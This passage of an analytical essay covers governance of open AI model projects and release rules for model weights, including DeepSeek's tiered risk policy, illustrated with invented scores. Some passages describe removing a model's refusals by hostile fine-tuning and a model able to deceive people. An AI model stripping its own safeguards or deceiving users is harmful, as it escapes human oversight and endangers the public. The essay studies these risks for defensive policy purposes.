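*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects, reports that Hugging Face's chief science officer held final authority over BigScience. Between 12 and 45 of the company's employees worked on the project full-time, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. This is compatible with the organisers' own account if people with final authority rarely had to use it. But Hugging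 Face employees helped to write all of these accounts, and a volunteer who lost an argument might describe the process differently.

BigScience participants' main joint decision about values was to adopt an ethical charter. A working group opened a shared document for suggestions, then held regular discussions for months. It struggled to get people involved until there was a draft to comment on. The project adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for ethical debates but left less room to discuss individual points. The charter's five main values are inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Some of its commitments are specific enough to check, such as developing tools to monitor and lower the energy use and carbon footprint of what BigScience produced.

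The drafters deliberately left the values unranked. They borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different values can coexist even when they conflict. That probably helped people from dozens of countries agree on a text, but an unranked list gives no guidance when openness is a reason to publish a model and responsibility is a reason to hold it back.

BigScience's participants first discussed a licence for BLOOM that would bar commercial use. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), they dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had less to do with harm than other features of a use. Instead they wrote a licence that lets anyone use the model but forbids certain applications. They chose these applications by drawing on the opinions of participants from several disciplines, the draft of the EU's AI Act, and the model card,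 which sets out the model's intended uses, limits and foreseeable misuses. *Stronger Together* (2023) uses BigScience as its example of how a charter, a licence and technical documentation can shape one another.

The founders of BigScience had largely decided to release a model before the participants set the terms of the release. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, describes the project as a collaboration whose goal was to release a language model publicly. Hugging Face published the weights in July 2022, and none of the organisers' accounts mentions a proposal to withhold them.

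The testing also depended on who took part, since participants proposed the tests and combined them at a joint event. The tests covered the model's inner workings, its performance on language tasks, and its biases. Jernite and colleagues warn that such bias tests can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. They list no tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Omitting these was reasonable for a model as weak as BLOOM, but a similar project today would have to recruit biologists and security specialists to cover these risks.

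More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the published results from 365 of them. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end. Most respondents thought the project had met nearly all its goals, but when asked what to do differently, most wanted more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier.

### BigCode's rules and its opt-out tool

Hugging Face and ServiceNow, an American business-software company, signed a research agreement and announced BigCode in September 2022. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) sets out the project's hierarchy for making decisions. Members of a working group first tried to settle a question among themselves. If they couldn't, the group's lead ran a further discussion, and a steering committee broke the tie as a last resort. The committee, led by one employee from each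 company, also had to approve new working groups.

By May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants. Applicants needed a professional background in research, so the project was more open to researchers than to the general public. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper on the next generation of models, presents the governance card as an example that other projects can follow. The card at least lets outsiders see who made the final decisions, which most companies that publish models don't disclose.

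BigCode concentrated on three risks: using programmers' code without their consent, leaking private information from that code, and helping people to write malicious or insecure software. It dealt with consent most thoroughly. Its training dataset, The Stack, contained 6.4 terabytes of code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. The authors had published this code under permissive licences, but many had chosen those licences before anyone trained language models on code. In November 2022 BigCode therefore introduced a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which works as follows:

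1. A programmer looks up which of their GitHub projects are in the dataset.
2. If they want to withdraw them, they follow a link that files a request through GitHub.
3. BigCode automatically checks that the request comes from the account that owns the projects.
4. It leaves the code out of future versions of the dataset. Its terms of use require people who downloaded an older version to update.

BigCode's opt-out gave individual programmers a right to refuse that no volunteer in BigScience had. They could use it without persuading a committee or taking part in the project. But it covered only their own copy of the code. Other people could have copied the code into their own projects, and BigCode couldn't remove it from a model it had already trained. By May 2023 people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times, and BigCode had to rely on them to update their copies.

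When BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. This small number is hard to interpret, since many of those affected had presumably never heard of the opt-out tool. Some of the people who opted out thought BigCode should have asked for permission first. BigCode also consulted 50 people through interviews and workshops, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out, though they liked having the choice. But they came mainly from North America and Europe, and people who attend workshops on data rights aren't typical programmers.

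To protect privacy, BigCode paid 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to mark names, passwords and other private details in samples of code, at a cost of $39,000. BigCode used the results to train a program that finds such details, then masked them before training StarCoder. Masking them before training mattered because nobody has a reliable way to remove a particular fact from a trained model.

BigCode did much less about malicious software. It removed malicious code from the dataset when someone reported it, and the licence for its first model, SantaCoder, prohibited using the model to generate malware. Hughes and colleagues do not describe any test of how well the models could generate it. Many participants were programmers, so they may have worked hardest on the harms that they or their colleagues stood to suffer.

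### EleutherAI and Ai2

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It became a non-profit institute in 2023, with Stella Biderman as executive director and funding from donors including Hugging Face and Stability AI. It publishes models for researchers to study, along with their training data and code. For each of the 16 original Pythia models, it published 154 snapshots from training so that others could see when a behaviour first appeared. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text. That year it also worked with AISI on an experiment in filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data.

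EleutherAI still has a large community, but its staff make the main decisions. Linåker and colleagues report that contributors can organise their own projects on its Discord server, and that staff sometimes ask the person who proposes a project to lead it. The core team makes the decisions about widely used software, such as its tool for testing language models. EleutherAI's interviewee said that thousands of people rely on this tool in their work, so a careless change could break their systems. The interviewee also thought that BigScience had suffered from committees, which took a lot of time and produced compromise rather than agreement.

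*Why Release a Large Language Model?*, a 2021 essay by EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy, argues that well-funded groups could already build models like EleutherAI's, whereas many safety researchers could study one only if somebody published it. The argument was convincing for the models of that time, but it depends on how a new model compares with what others already have. EleutherAI doesn't seem to have published a general rule on what it would withhold.

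Ai2 is more like an ordinary employer, with salaried researchers and a chief executive who answers to a board. Ali Farhadi took that job in 2023. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014, and he and later his estate paid for most of its work. Linåker and colleagues found that Ai2 has authority over its own models but relies heavily on partners and donors, which gives them some informal influence. That reliance grew in August 2025, when the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's work on open models for science, including $77 million from Nvidia.

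Ai2 usually publishes everything. For its OLMo models, whose latest generation appeared in November 2025, it releases the weights, training data, code and snapshots from training. It was at first more cautious with Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo, which it rated as a medium risk and published under a special licence. In 2024 it switched Dolma to an ordinary open-data licence. It also built OLMoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word.

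Users of a company's open model can alter it but usually have no vote on its release. Linåker and colleagues found that Meta and Hugging Face developed their Llama and SmolLM models with minimal outside collaboration before release. Users can send requests, and the company decides whether to act on them. Outsiders still had a large influence on what became of Llama after its release. Meta's interviewee counted 650 million downloads of Llama models and their derivatives, and about 60,000 modified versions that people had uploaded.

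Volunteers in a non-profit don't necessarily get a vote on its decisions. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that makes the Bielik models, collected over 60,000 survey responses from its community on whether texts were toxic, but its founders still make the critical decisions about training.

### What open communities contribute to safety

People outside a project can improve its safety without having a vote. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco, including people from EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face, Meta and Google DeepMind. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of that meeting, argues that openness lets independent researchers examine a system, allows many people to develop protections, and brings in cultures and languages that a single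 company might neglect. The hosts already favoured openness, and a year before the meeting they had organised an open letter that called it "an antidote not a poison".

Researchers can inspect the datasets used to train OLMo and BLOOM for private or illegal material. EleutherAI's testing software lets different groups run the same test in the same way, so they can check a developer's published scores. With open models, researchers can also see the probabilities behind an answer, which some measures of accuracy require and closed services often hide.

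François and colleagues also compiled a list of existing safety tools and found large gaps in what was available. They found no open benchmark for testing whether a model is safe for children. Filters for child abuse images mostly recognise images that investigators already know about, so they miss newly generated ones. Laws against possessing such images also make it hard to share material for building better filters. Most methods for training a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals, were research prototypes that ordinary developers couldn't easily use.

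After the meeting, Columbia and Mozilla helped to launch ROOST, a non-profit that builds safety tools anyone can use for free. It began in February 2025 with more than $27 million from backers including OpenAI, Google and the gaming company Roblox. That October, OpenAI worked with ROOST to release gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a policy the user writes. Few small companies or volunteer-run forums could have built such models themselves.

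Tools like these help people who want to use open models responsibly, who are surely the majority, but do little about someone who downloads a model to misuse it. The meeting focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little technical skill. François and colleagues acknowledge that they left out advanced attacks and did not explore who should be accountable for harm.

### Whether many reviewers make a model safer

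Making something public allows people to review it but does not ensure that they do. Supporters of open-source software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but the record is mixed even in software. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free program that encrypted much of the world's web traffic. The flaw had been in public view for about two years, but the project had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

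Models are harder to review than software because nobody can find a fault by reading a file of weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, argues that people who have only the weights can see what a model does but must guess why. They also need the training data and code to test or challenge the developer's work properly. If he's right, the argument that having many reviewers improves safety is much stronger for OLMo and Pythia than for most popular open-weight models. Landay probably understates what people can learn from weights alone, since researchers can still find a great deal by running tests, as AISI did with its cyber tasks.

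Reviewers also give some models more attention than others. Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research in which 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads. Developers gathered around a new model and soon moved on to the next, and many of their comments were requests for help or documentation. An obscure model may therefore get no review, and even a popular one gets most of its attention early.

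Outside review is worth far more early in a project than after release. Researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION's image dataset because it was public, but only in December 2023, more than a year and a half after its release, when developers had already trained models on it. BigCode published The Stack some months before it trained StarCoder, so programmers could object while their objections could still change the model. Marin, a newer project that Linåker and colleagues mention, goes further by making its whole research process public from the first day.

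There seems to be no good comparison of the safety of similar models built with and without wide participation. Such a comparison would be difficult because volunteer projects usually also have less money, smaller models and different aims. The cases of BigScience and BigCode suggest that wide participation helps with problems that participants recognise and care about, such as consent, privacy and neglected languages. The argument that it helps with dangerous capabilities is much weaker, because testing whether a model could help to make a biological weapon requires a few specialists, who may have good reasons not to publish their test questions.

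*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone can't justify trust in leading AI companies, partly because the evidence needs expert interpretation. It proposes independent auditors with deep access to each company. An open project already gives outsiders much of that access, but it usually has no particular expert whose job is to use it and report by a certain date.

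### Responsibility, money and borrowed computers

It's often unclear who must act on a problem once somebody finds it. BigScience considered becoming a legal entity but decided this would take too long. Staying informal made it easier for company researchers to join without formal permission from their employers. It also meant that BigScience couldn't pay contributors and that outsiders had no organisation to hold to the charter. The organised work ended in May 2022, before the release of BLOOM. Anyone who finds a serious problem with the model today would probably have to take it to Hugging Face, which hosts the weights.

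BigCode made a more practical commitment for its dataset, The Stack. It planned to update the dataset about every three months to remove code that people had withdrawn or reported, and to stop distributing it in its current form if it could no longer maintain it. This doesn't solve the problem of existing copies, but it establishes what should happen when volunteers leave or money runs out, which every project of this kind should decide in advance.

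Small budgets limit what these projects can test. The two host companies gave BigCode the equivalent of six full-time employees, and volunteers contributed at least as much time. These people had to collect the data, train the models and run the community as well as work on safety. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved what it did without Hugging Face repeatedly assigning its own staff to meet deadlines.

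Projects that borrow computers have to work around when those computers are available. BigScience could use the Jean Zay supercomputer only at certain times, so its training data had to be ready by a fixed date. Its organisers thought they should first agree on how to govern the data, then choose sources, and only then prepare and analyse the material. They didn't have time to do this in order, so groups worked on several stages at once, with mixed results by their own account. A company can also rush its safety work to meet a launch date, but its managers can postpone the launch, whereas BigScience's volunteers couldn't change the supercomputer's schedule.

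The strongest veto over a volunteer project may belong to whoever lends it computers, because they can refuse. Nvidia would gain more of this power by buying Hugging Face, which coordinated BigScience, co-led BigCode and helped to fund EleutherAI. Nvidia is also paying for about half of Ai2's $152 million programme. There is no sign that it has used its money to influence a safety decision at any of these groups. But a project that wanted to do without Nvidia's support would have few alternatives. The most promising might be a public supercomputer such as Jean Zay, which also runs on Nvidia's chips.

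## Rules for deciding whether to publish the weights

BigScience decided that it would publish BLOOM's weights before it had built the model, which did little harm because the model was so weak. A developer whose models are only months behind the best closed ones has to decide separately for each model, ideally using a rule it wrote before it knew which decision would suit it. DeepSeek issued one of the most detailed rules of this kind in December 2026.

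### DeepSeek's policy

On the evening of 3 December DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on "systemic" AI risks to its website's transparency centre. The summary was gone by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on copies users had saved. The report gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or may have dropped it, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules are in force.

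DeepSeek opens the document by restating its commitment to open weights, and it accepts that the safeguards on its own service do not come with a downloaded model. It therefore decides separately whether to offer each model through its website and its API, which other companies' programs use to connect to the model, and whether to publish the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that permission for hosted access does not extend to the weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model indefinitely without publishing its weights.

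The policy covers four areas of risk:

- Cyberattacks, meaning the model's ability to carry out attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological weapons, where DeepSeek asks whether the model makes it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread them.
- Harmful manipulation, which includes persuading or deceiving large numbers of people and swaying individuals who make important decisions.
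- Loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its intended goals and people can no longer steer it or shut it down.

Assessors ask what a model can do in each area, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) gives DeepSeek's example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for published weights, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the tendency into the model.

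DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with frontier models, the most capable of any kind. It uses the comparison to place the model on one of three levels in each area.

| Level | Result in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an internal committee |
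| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

If DeepSeek might publish a model, it tests the model without the safeguards of its hosted service. At L2, it also prefers safeguards that keep working after release, which favours changes to the model itself over filters around it.

A red line marks an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its five red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation that DeepSeek had also hired to assess one of its models. Each line combines the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. A made-up example is a small terrorist group that runs a model on its own computers and gets enough practical help from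 it to produce a dangerous virus. DeepSeek concedes that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only begun, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report.

For each possible harm, the assessors must record how severe and likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, and how much risk the model adds by itself and cumulatively. If they find the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

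The committee that approves releases at L2 and L3 has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. DeepSeek had not previously disclosed that it had such a committee. Some committee members presumably work on the models they must judge, and all of them work for a company that its founder controls. OpenAI's equivalent committee at least belongs to a separate foundation. 刘 doubts that companies will keep their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests, and DeepSeek's arrangement does not resolve that doubt.

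Outsiders could check part of the policy. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. Much less was public in September 2025, when the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had to rely on an unnamed person to report that DeepSeek tested for such risks. But DeepSeek need only record the safety margin at L3 internally, and 程 asks how the company would quantify it.

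### Classifying an invented model

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model and scored it from 0 to 100 in each area, where a higher score means the model could cause more harm. The numbers here are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 66 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 55 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
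| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 58 | 40 | L2 |

On loss of control, the model only equals the best open-weight model, but that is enough for L2. Its average score is about 56, compared with 51 for the open-weight models and 68 for the frontier models. It has overtaken the frontier models in biology and chemistry, but someone who looked only at the average would miss this and take it for a good open model that was behind them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek avoids this mistake by classifying each area separately.

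DeepSeek can't publish the harmless parts of a model and keep the rest, so in practice the strictest level applies to the whole file. The committee would have to look hardest at biology and chemistry. Suppose its experts translate the red line for that area into a score of 80. They estimate that the unprotected model's true score is 72, give or take 6, so it could be as high as 78, which would leave a margin of 2 points. One member might accept that margin, while another might want 10 points because people will keep finding better ways to fine-tune the model after its release.

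If the committee decides against publishing the weights, DeepSeek could still offer the model through its own service, where it can filter requests about pathogens. It could also try to remove the dangerous knowledge and test the model again, or publish a weaker version. Without these options, the committee would face more pressure to approve publication, because a refusal would waste all the money spent on training.

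### What a release adds

DeepSeek's levels depend on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate over open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that an open model is dangerous to name the threat, then establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope with it. These steps are needed to judge how much risk the model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. They concluded that research at the time was not enough to show the marginal risk of open models.

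In a study from the same period, Christopher Mouton and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, measured how much a language model adds by having teams plan a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Those models are long obsolete, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about a model released today. Tests of newer models still need an internet-only group for comparison, because a model adds little if it explains something any search engine would find.

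The answer also depends heavily on what one compares the release with. Suppose 200 people want to use a model for a serious cyberattack. They can reach a capable closed model, but its provider detects and stops 180 of them, so 20 succeed. Another developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, which all 200 can use unmonitored. The release has helped 180 more attackers without advancing the state of the art. If an equally capable open-weight model had already been public, the release would have added roughly nothing, since all 200 could have used the existing one.

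DeepSeek compares each model with open-weight and frontier models separately. Thinking Machines Lab also used open-weight models as its baseline when it judged that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. A developer that justifies releasing weights on the grounds that closed models already have the same capabilities is using a much more permissive baseline.

Moonshot seems to use that permissive baseline. Its stated aim is not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" through open weights, which most naturally means the frontier set by the most capable model of any kind, open or closed. On that reading, Moonshot could publish a model far more dangerous than any other open one, provided some closed model was more capable still. Kimi K3 met the aim easily, since it trailed the leading American models in AISI's cyber tests. But it also beat GLM-5.2, the previous open leader,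 so people could download a more capable model than before. Under DeepSeek's rules, a model in that position would be at L2 for cyberattacks and would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

The aim also covers only cyber capability. Moonshot takes other precautions, such as filtering its training data, but a developer needs a separate rule for biology.

### Thresholds that move and thresholds that stay put

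A relative threshold depends on what other developers' models can do, while an absolute threshold depends on how much harm a model makes possible, regardless of whether others have similar models. Moonshot's "absolute frontier" is a relative threshold despite its wording, because it moves whenever a rival releases a better model.

Relative thresholds are popular for good reasons. A developer can run the same benchmark on its own model and a competitor's and compare the scores within days, whereas nobody knows exactly what score would show that a model could let an amateur make a weapon. Under a relative threshold, a developer also isn't penalized for a danger that already exists. But relative thresholds allow two outcomes that an absolute threshold would prevent.

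One problem with judging each model against the best public one is that risk can build up in small steps. Suppose a harmful ability becomes dangerous at a score of 75, and the best public model scores 60. Developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best public one. Four of them release models in turn, each adding 4 points, so the best public score rises to 64, 68, 72 and then 76. The fourth release crosses the danger threshold even though every developer followed the rule.

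The developers could prevent this by measuring every release against the original 60. The second model, at 68, would then exceed the limit, and they would have to stop and consider whether to release it. DeepSeek's requirement to record a model's cumulative contribution could serve this purpose, but only if its assessors use a fixed starting point and count other developers' releases as well as their own.

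The other problem is that a model can become publishable without becoming safer. The hypothetical model above scored 72 in biology and chemistry. Suppose DeepSeek withholds it in January because the margin is too small, and its competitors keep improving.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | Withheld model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 55 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| July | 66 | 84 | 72 | L2 |
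| December | 75 | 90 | 72 | L1 |

In July DeepSeek must still carry out a red-line analysis, so its committee could refuse again for the same reason. By December another developer has published a more capable model, and DeepSeek needs only an ordinary evaluation to release the same weights that the committee thought too dangerous in January.

DeepSeek's policy combines both kinds of threshold. It uses other developers' models to decide how closely to examine its own, then uses red lines to decide whether the danger is too great. This is a sensible use of limited time, since most models are well behind the leaders and don't need months of expert attention. Its weakness is that a model at L1 never gets the red-line analysis. If a less careful developer publishes a model that crosses a red line, every weaker model drops to L1 in that area, including any that also cross the line.

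The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes that Meta's models might help cause, such as a fully automated break-in at a company with good security or the spread of biological weapons to people with limited skills. If a model would "uniquely enable" a way of causing one of these outcomes and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would help significantly but not be enough on its own, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among eight developers whose policies include conditions for halting development.

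These are closer to absolute thresholds than anything in Moonshot's aim, because Meta would have to consider the break-in or the weapon even if its model were years behind. But competitors' models still matter because of the word "uniquely". Read literally, it means that Meta's model no longer meets the threshold once another public model can do the same thing. Closed developers have left themselves similar flexibility. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

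*Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese models in absolute terms, by the harm they make possible, however far they trail American ones. This is a fair point, since a model a year behind the leaders may be more than good enough for an attack on a hospital. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* adds that before publishing the weights, a developer has to notice when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Comparing the model with its rivals will not show when that happens.

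An absolute line should not be fixed forever, though. If software companies fix the kinds of flaws a model can find, the model itself becomes less dangerous, and its developer has a good reason to publish it. A developer that moves its line because another company has published a similar model needs a different argument.

### When an equal model is already public

The usual argument for releasing weights is that withholding a model achieves little once people can download one that is just as good, because attackers will use that one instead. Withholding it also leaves researchers with one less model to study and businesses with one less choice, and the developer loses users to competitors that release theirs. Connor Leahy made a similar argument for EleutherAI's early models, and DeepSeek accepts this reasoning for everything at L1.

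This argument is hard to answer when the new model really is equal to one whose weights are already public. Refusing to publish would then be mostly symbolic. But two models with the same benchmark score can differ a lot in practice. One may run on a single laptop while the other needs a rack of expensive chips. One may also work better in the attacker's language or be easier to fine-tune. If only a few hundred groups can afford to run the existing model, an equally capable one that runs on ordinary hardware adds a great deal of marginal risk. Developers compete hard on these features, so a new model rarely just duplicates an existing one.

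The argument is also much weaker when a developer only expects someone else to publish an equal model soon. Others can't check that forecast as they could check an existing release, and each developer's release helps make everyone else's forecast come true. If five developers have equally capable models and each expects one of the other four to publish, all five may release a model that none of them would have released alone.

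Withholding a model can be worthwhile even when the forecast is right. A developer that waits four months gives security teams up to four more months to use the best hosted models to find and repair weaknesses. The delay helps less in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare, but it still removes four months in which someone might misuse the model.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can use such a delay for a staged release, widening access step by step, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. More recently, Z.ai carried out a security review of GLM-5.3 and issued warnings before publishing the weights, while Mistral offered Mistral Large 4 as a hosted preview ahead of the weights.

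Z.ai's order of events mainly helps defenders. A warning that a model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw gives software companies and security teams a reason to look for such flaws first. The warning's value depends on how specific it is, who receives it and how long they have before the weights are released. A company can't do much with only two days' notice.

A hosted preview is more useful to the developer. Mistral could see how people used the model and which safeguards they got around, and could have changed its plans while the weights were still on its own servers. But a preview that reveals no serious misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt something seriously harmful and 20,000 people try the preview. The expected number of such users is 0.2, and there is about an 82% chance that the developer sees none. If two million people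 later use the downloaded model, the expected number is about 20. The worst of them may also have avoided the preview because they knew that Mistral could watch them and that the weights would follow.

The hosted preview also keeps the model's safeguards in place, so it can't show what people will do after removing them. A developer needs to test that separately on a copy without safeguards.

A company may take the same steps for commercial reasons. A preview lets customers try a model and the company charge for it before competitors can host it. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, ranked Mistral last. Given that ranking, a preview's timing alone is weak evidence that it is a safety measure. The best evidence would be a statement, made before the preview began, of what findings would lead Mistral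 to withhold the weights. Without one, a staged release may be only a launch schedule. DeepSeek's policy has a similar gap, since at L2 the company must consider a staged release but can decide against it.

### Alibaba's withheld flagship

Alibaba has not released the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, but it still publishes those of smaller models. It released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B at the start of December 2026, TechNode reported. Millions of people have downloaded Qwen models, so Alibaba's reasons for withholding the flagship matter to more users than most developers' reasons would.

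There is some evidence of concern about safety. According to 观察者网, Alibaba and Tencent both announced in late 2026 that they would make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks, to lower the risk of publishing the weights. But this doesn't explain why Alibaba would not publish its flagship, since the same treatment should in principle make that model safer to publish too.

Alibaba's business and past behaviour support the commercial explanation for withholding weights. The company runs one of the world's largest cloud services, and customers who want a model that nobody else can host have to buy access from Alibaba. It also offered Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September only through its own service, well before Chinese companies began to talk publicly about the cyber risks of open weights. This timing makes revenue the likelier main motive, but that is an inference,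 and safety concerns could also play a part. China's draft export controls may soon give companies a legal reason to withhold weights as well.

What Alibaba does next may not show why it withheld its flagship model. A company that withheld a model for fear of misuse might publish it a year later, once others had released equally capable ones, but so might a company that withheld it to make money and now had a better model to sell. Alibaba could help by publishing the flagship's scores on tests of dangerous abilities and the level at which it would withhold a model. If the flagship scored far below that level, safety could not be the reason for withholding it.

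### Making release tiers a general practice

Some researchers want every developer of advanced models to follow a tiered system, in which the results of a risk assessment determine how open a release can be. They found that developers' safety practices differ widely and that there is no common standard for deciding when to publish weights. Under their proposal, a developer would have to show that a model was safe enough for a given degree of openness, and could not cite commercial pressure or a belief in open source as a reason to release it.

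The proposal improves on the debate between supporters and opponents of open weights because it lets a developer publish most models freely and be cautious with the few that might do serious damage. It also allows options between a public download and a closed service, such as giving the weights to selected laboratories for research they couldn't do through hosted access.

Weights shared under those middle tiers can leak, however, as those of the first Llama model did. A laboratory that receives weights must be able to protect them about as well as the developer does, which rules out many universities. For the most dangerous models, it might be safer to let researchers run experiments on the developer's machines.

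The burden of proof is a harder problem, because nobody can demonstrate that a published model will remain safe against every fine-tuning method invented over the next ten years. A strict reading of "demonstrated safety" would therefore keep nearly every capable model closed, while under a loose one, developers could publish models with dangers their tests had missed. DeepSeek's safety margin is a reasonable compromise because it allows for errors and later improvements, but someone has to decide how wide it should be. If each developer decides for itself, the ones most eager to publish will choose the narrowest margins.

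The tiers would also have to apply widely. If nine developers withhold a model at some level of danger and a tenth publishes an equivalent, people who want to misuse such a model can use the tenth developer's. Under relative rules like DeepSeek's, the other nine could then lower their classifications and publish too. Common absolute thresholds would prevent that, but they would not stop the tenth developer from publishing first. Stopping it would require an authority that could refuse a release, and most of the committees that now hold that power answer to the company that wants to publish.

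## Testing a model without the developer's safeguards

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer deciding whether to do it needs to know how much the model could help someone who wants to do harm and is willing to alter it. Most published safety scores are of little use for this because they measure how often a model declines harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can train it to stop declining.

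### Why a test of the hosted service isn't enough

A test of a hosted service measures its filters and the model's trained refusals together. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that neither gives reliable assurance for a downloaded copy. Users can undo the safeguards in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only make this laborious, and at present it isn't very laborious. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that current defences fail after a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning and that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from some 7,000 open-weight models.

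Suppose a developer asks four versions of a model the same 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and experts count the answers that would really help. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the model | Useful answers | What prevents the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 1 | Filters and refusals |
| Downloaded and unaltered | 8 | Refusals |
| Refusals removed | 60 | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
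| Trained further for harm | 75 | Gaps that the extra training didn't fill |

Someone who tested only the hosted service would think the model nearly harmless. The release decision should depend on its scores of 60 with refusals removed and 75 after further training. If those scores had been 5 and 7, publishing the model would be much easier to defend, however badly its filters worked. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from August 2026, also distinguishes dangerous capabilities a model lacks from those its safety training only suppresses. Fine-tuning a model for harm is one way to tell which is the case.

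Refusal scores reveal little about what a model can do without its safeguards, as the launch announcement for Thinking Machines' own model, *Inkling*, shows. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0% for handling harmful requests safely. The other open-weight models in the comparison ranged from 77.6% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra down to 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inkling also scored 95.9% on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. These are good results for a business that wants to offer customers the unaltered model. They don't show whether Inkling could provide more information about weapons than DeepSeek V4 Pro if someone removed the refusals from both.

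### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after the delay for more safety tests. It also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study of how an attacker might misuse them. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

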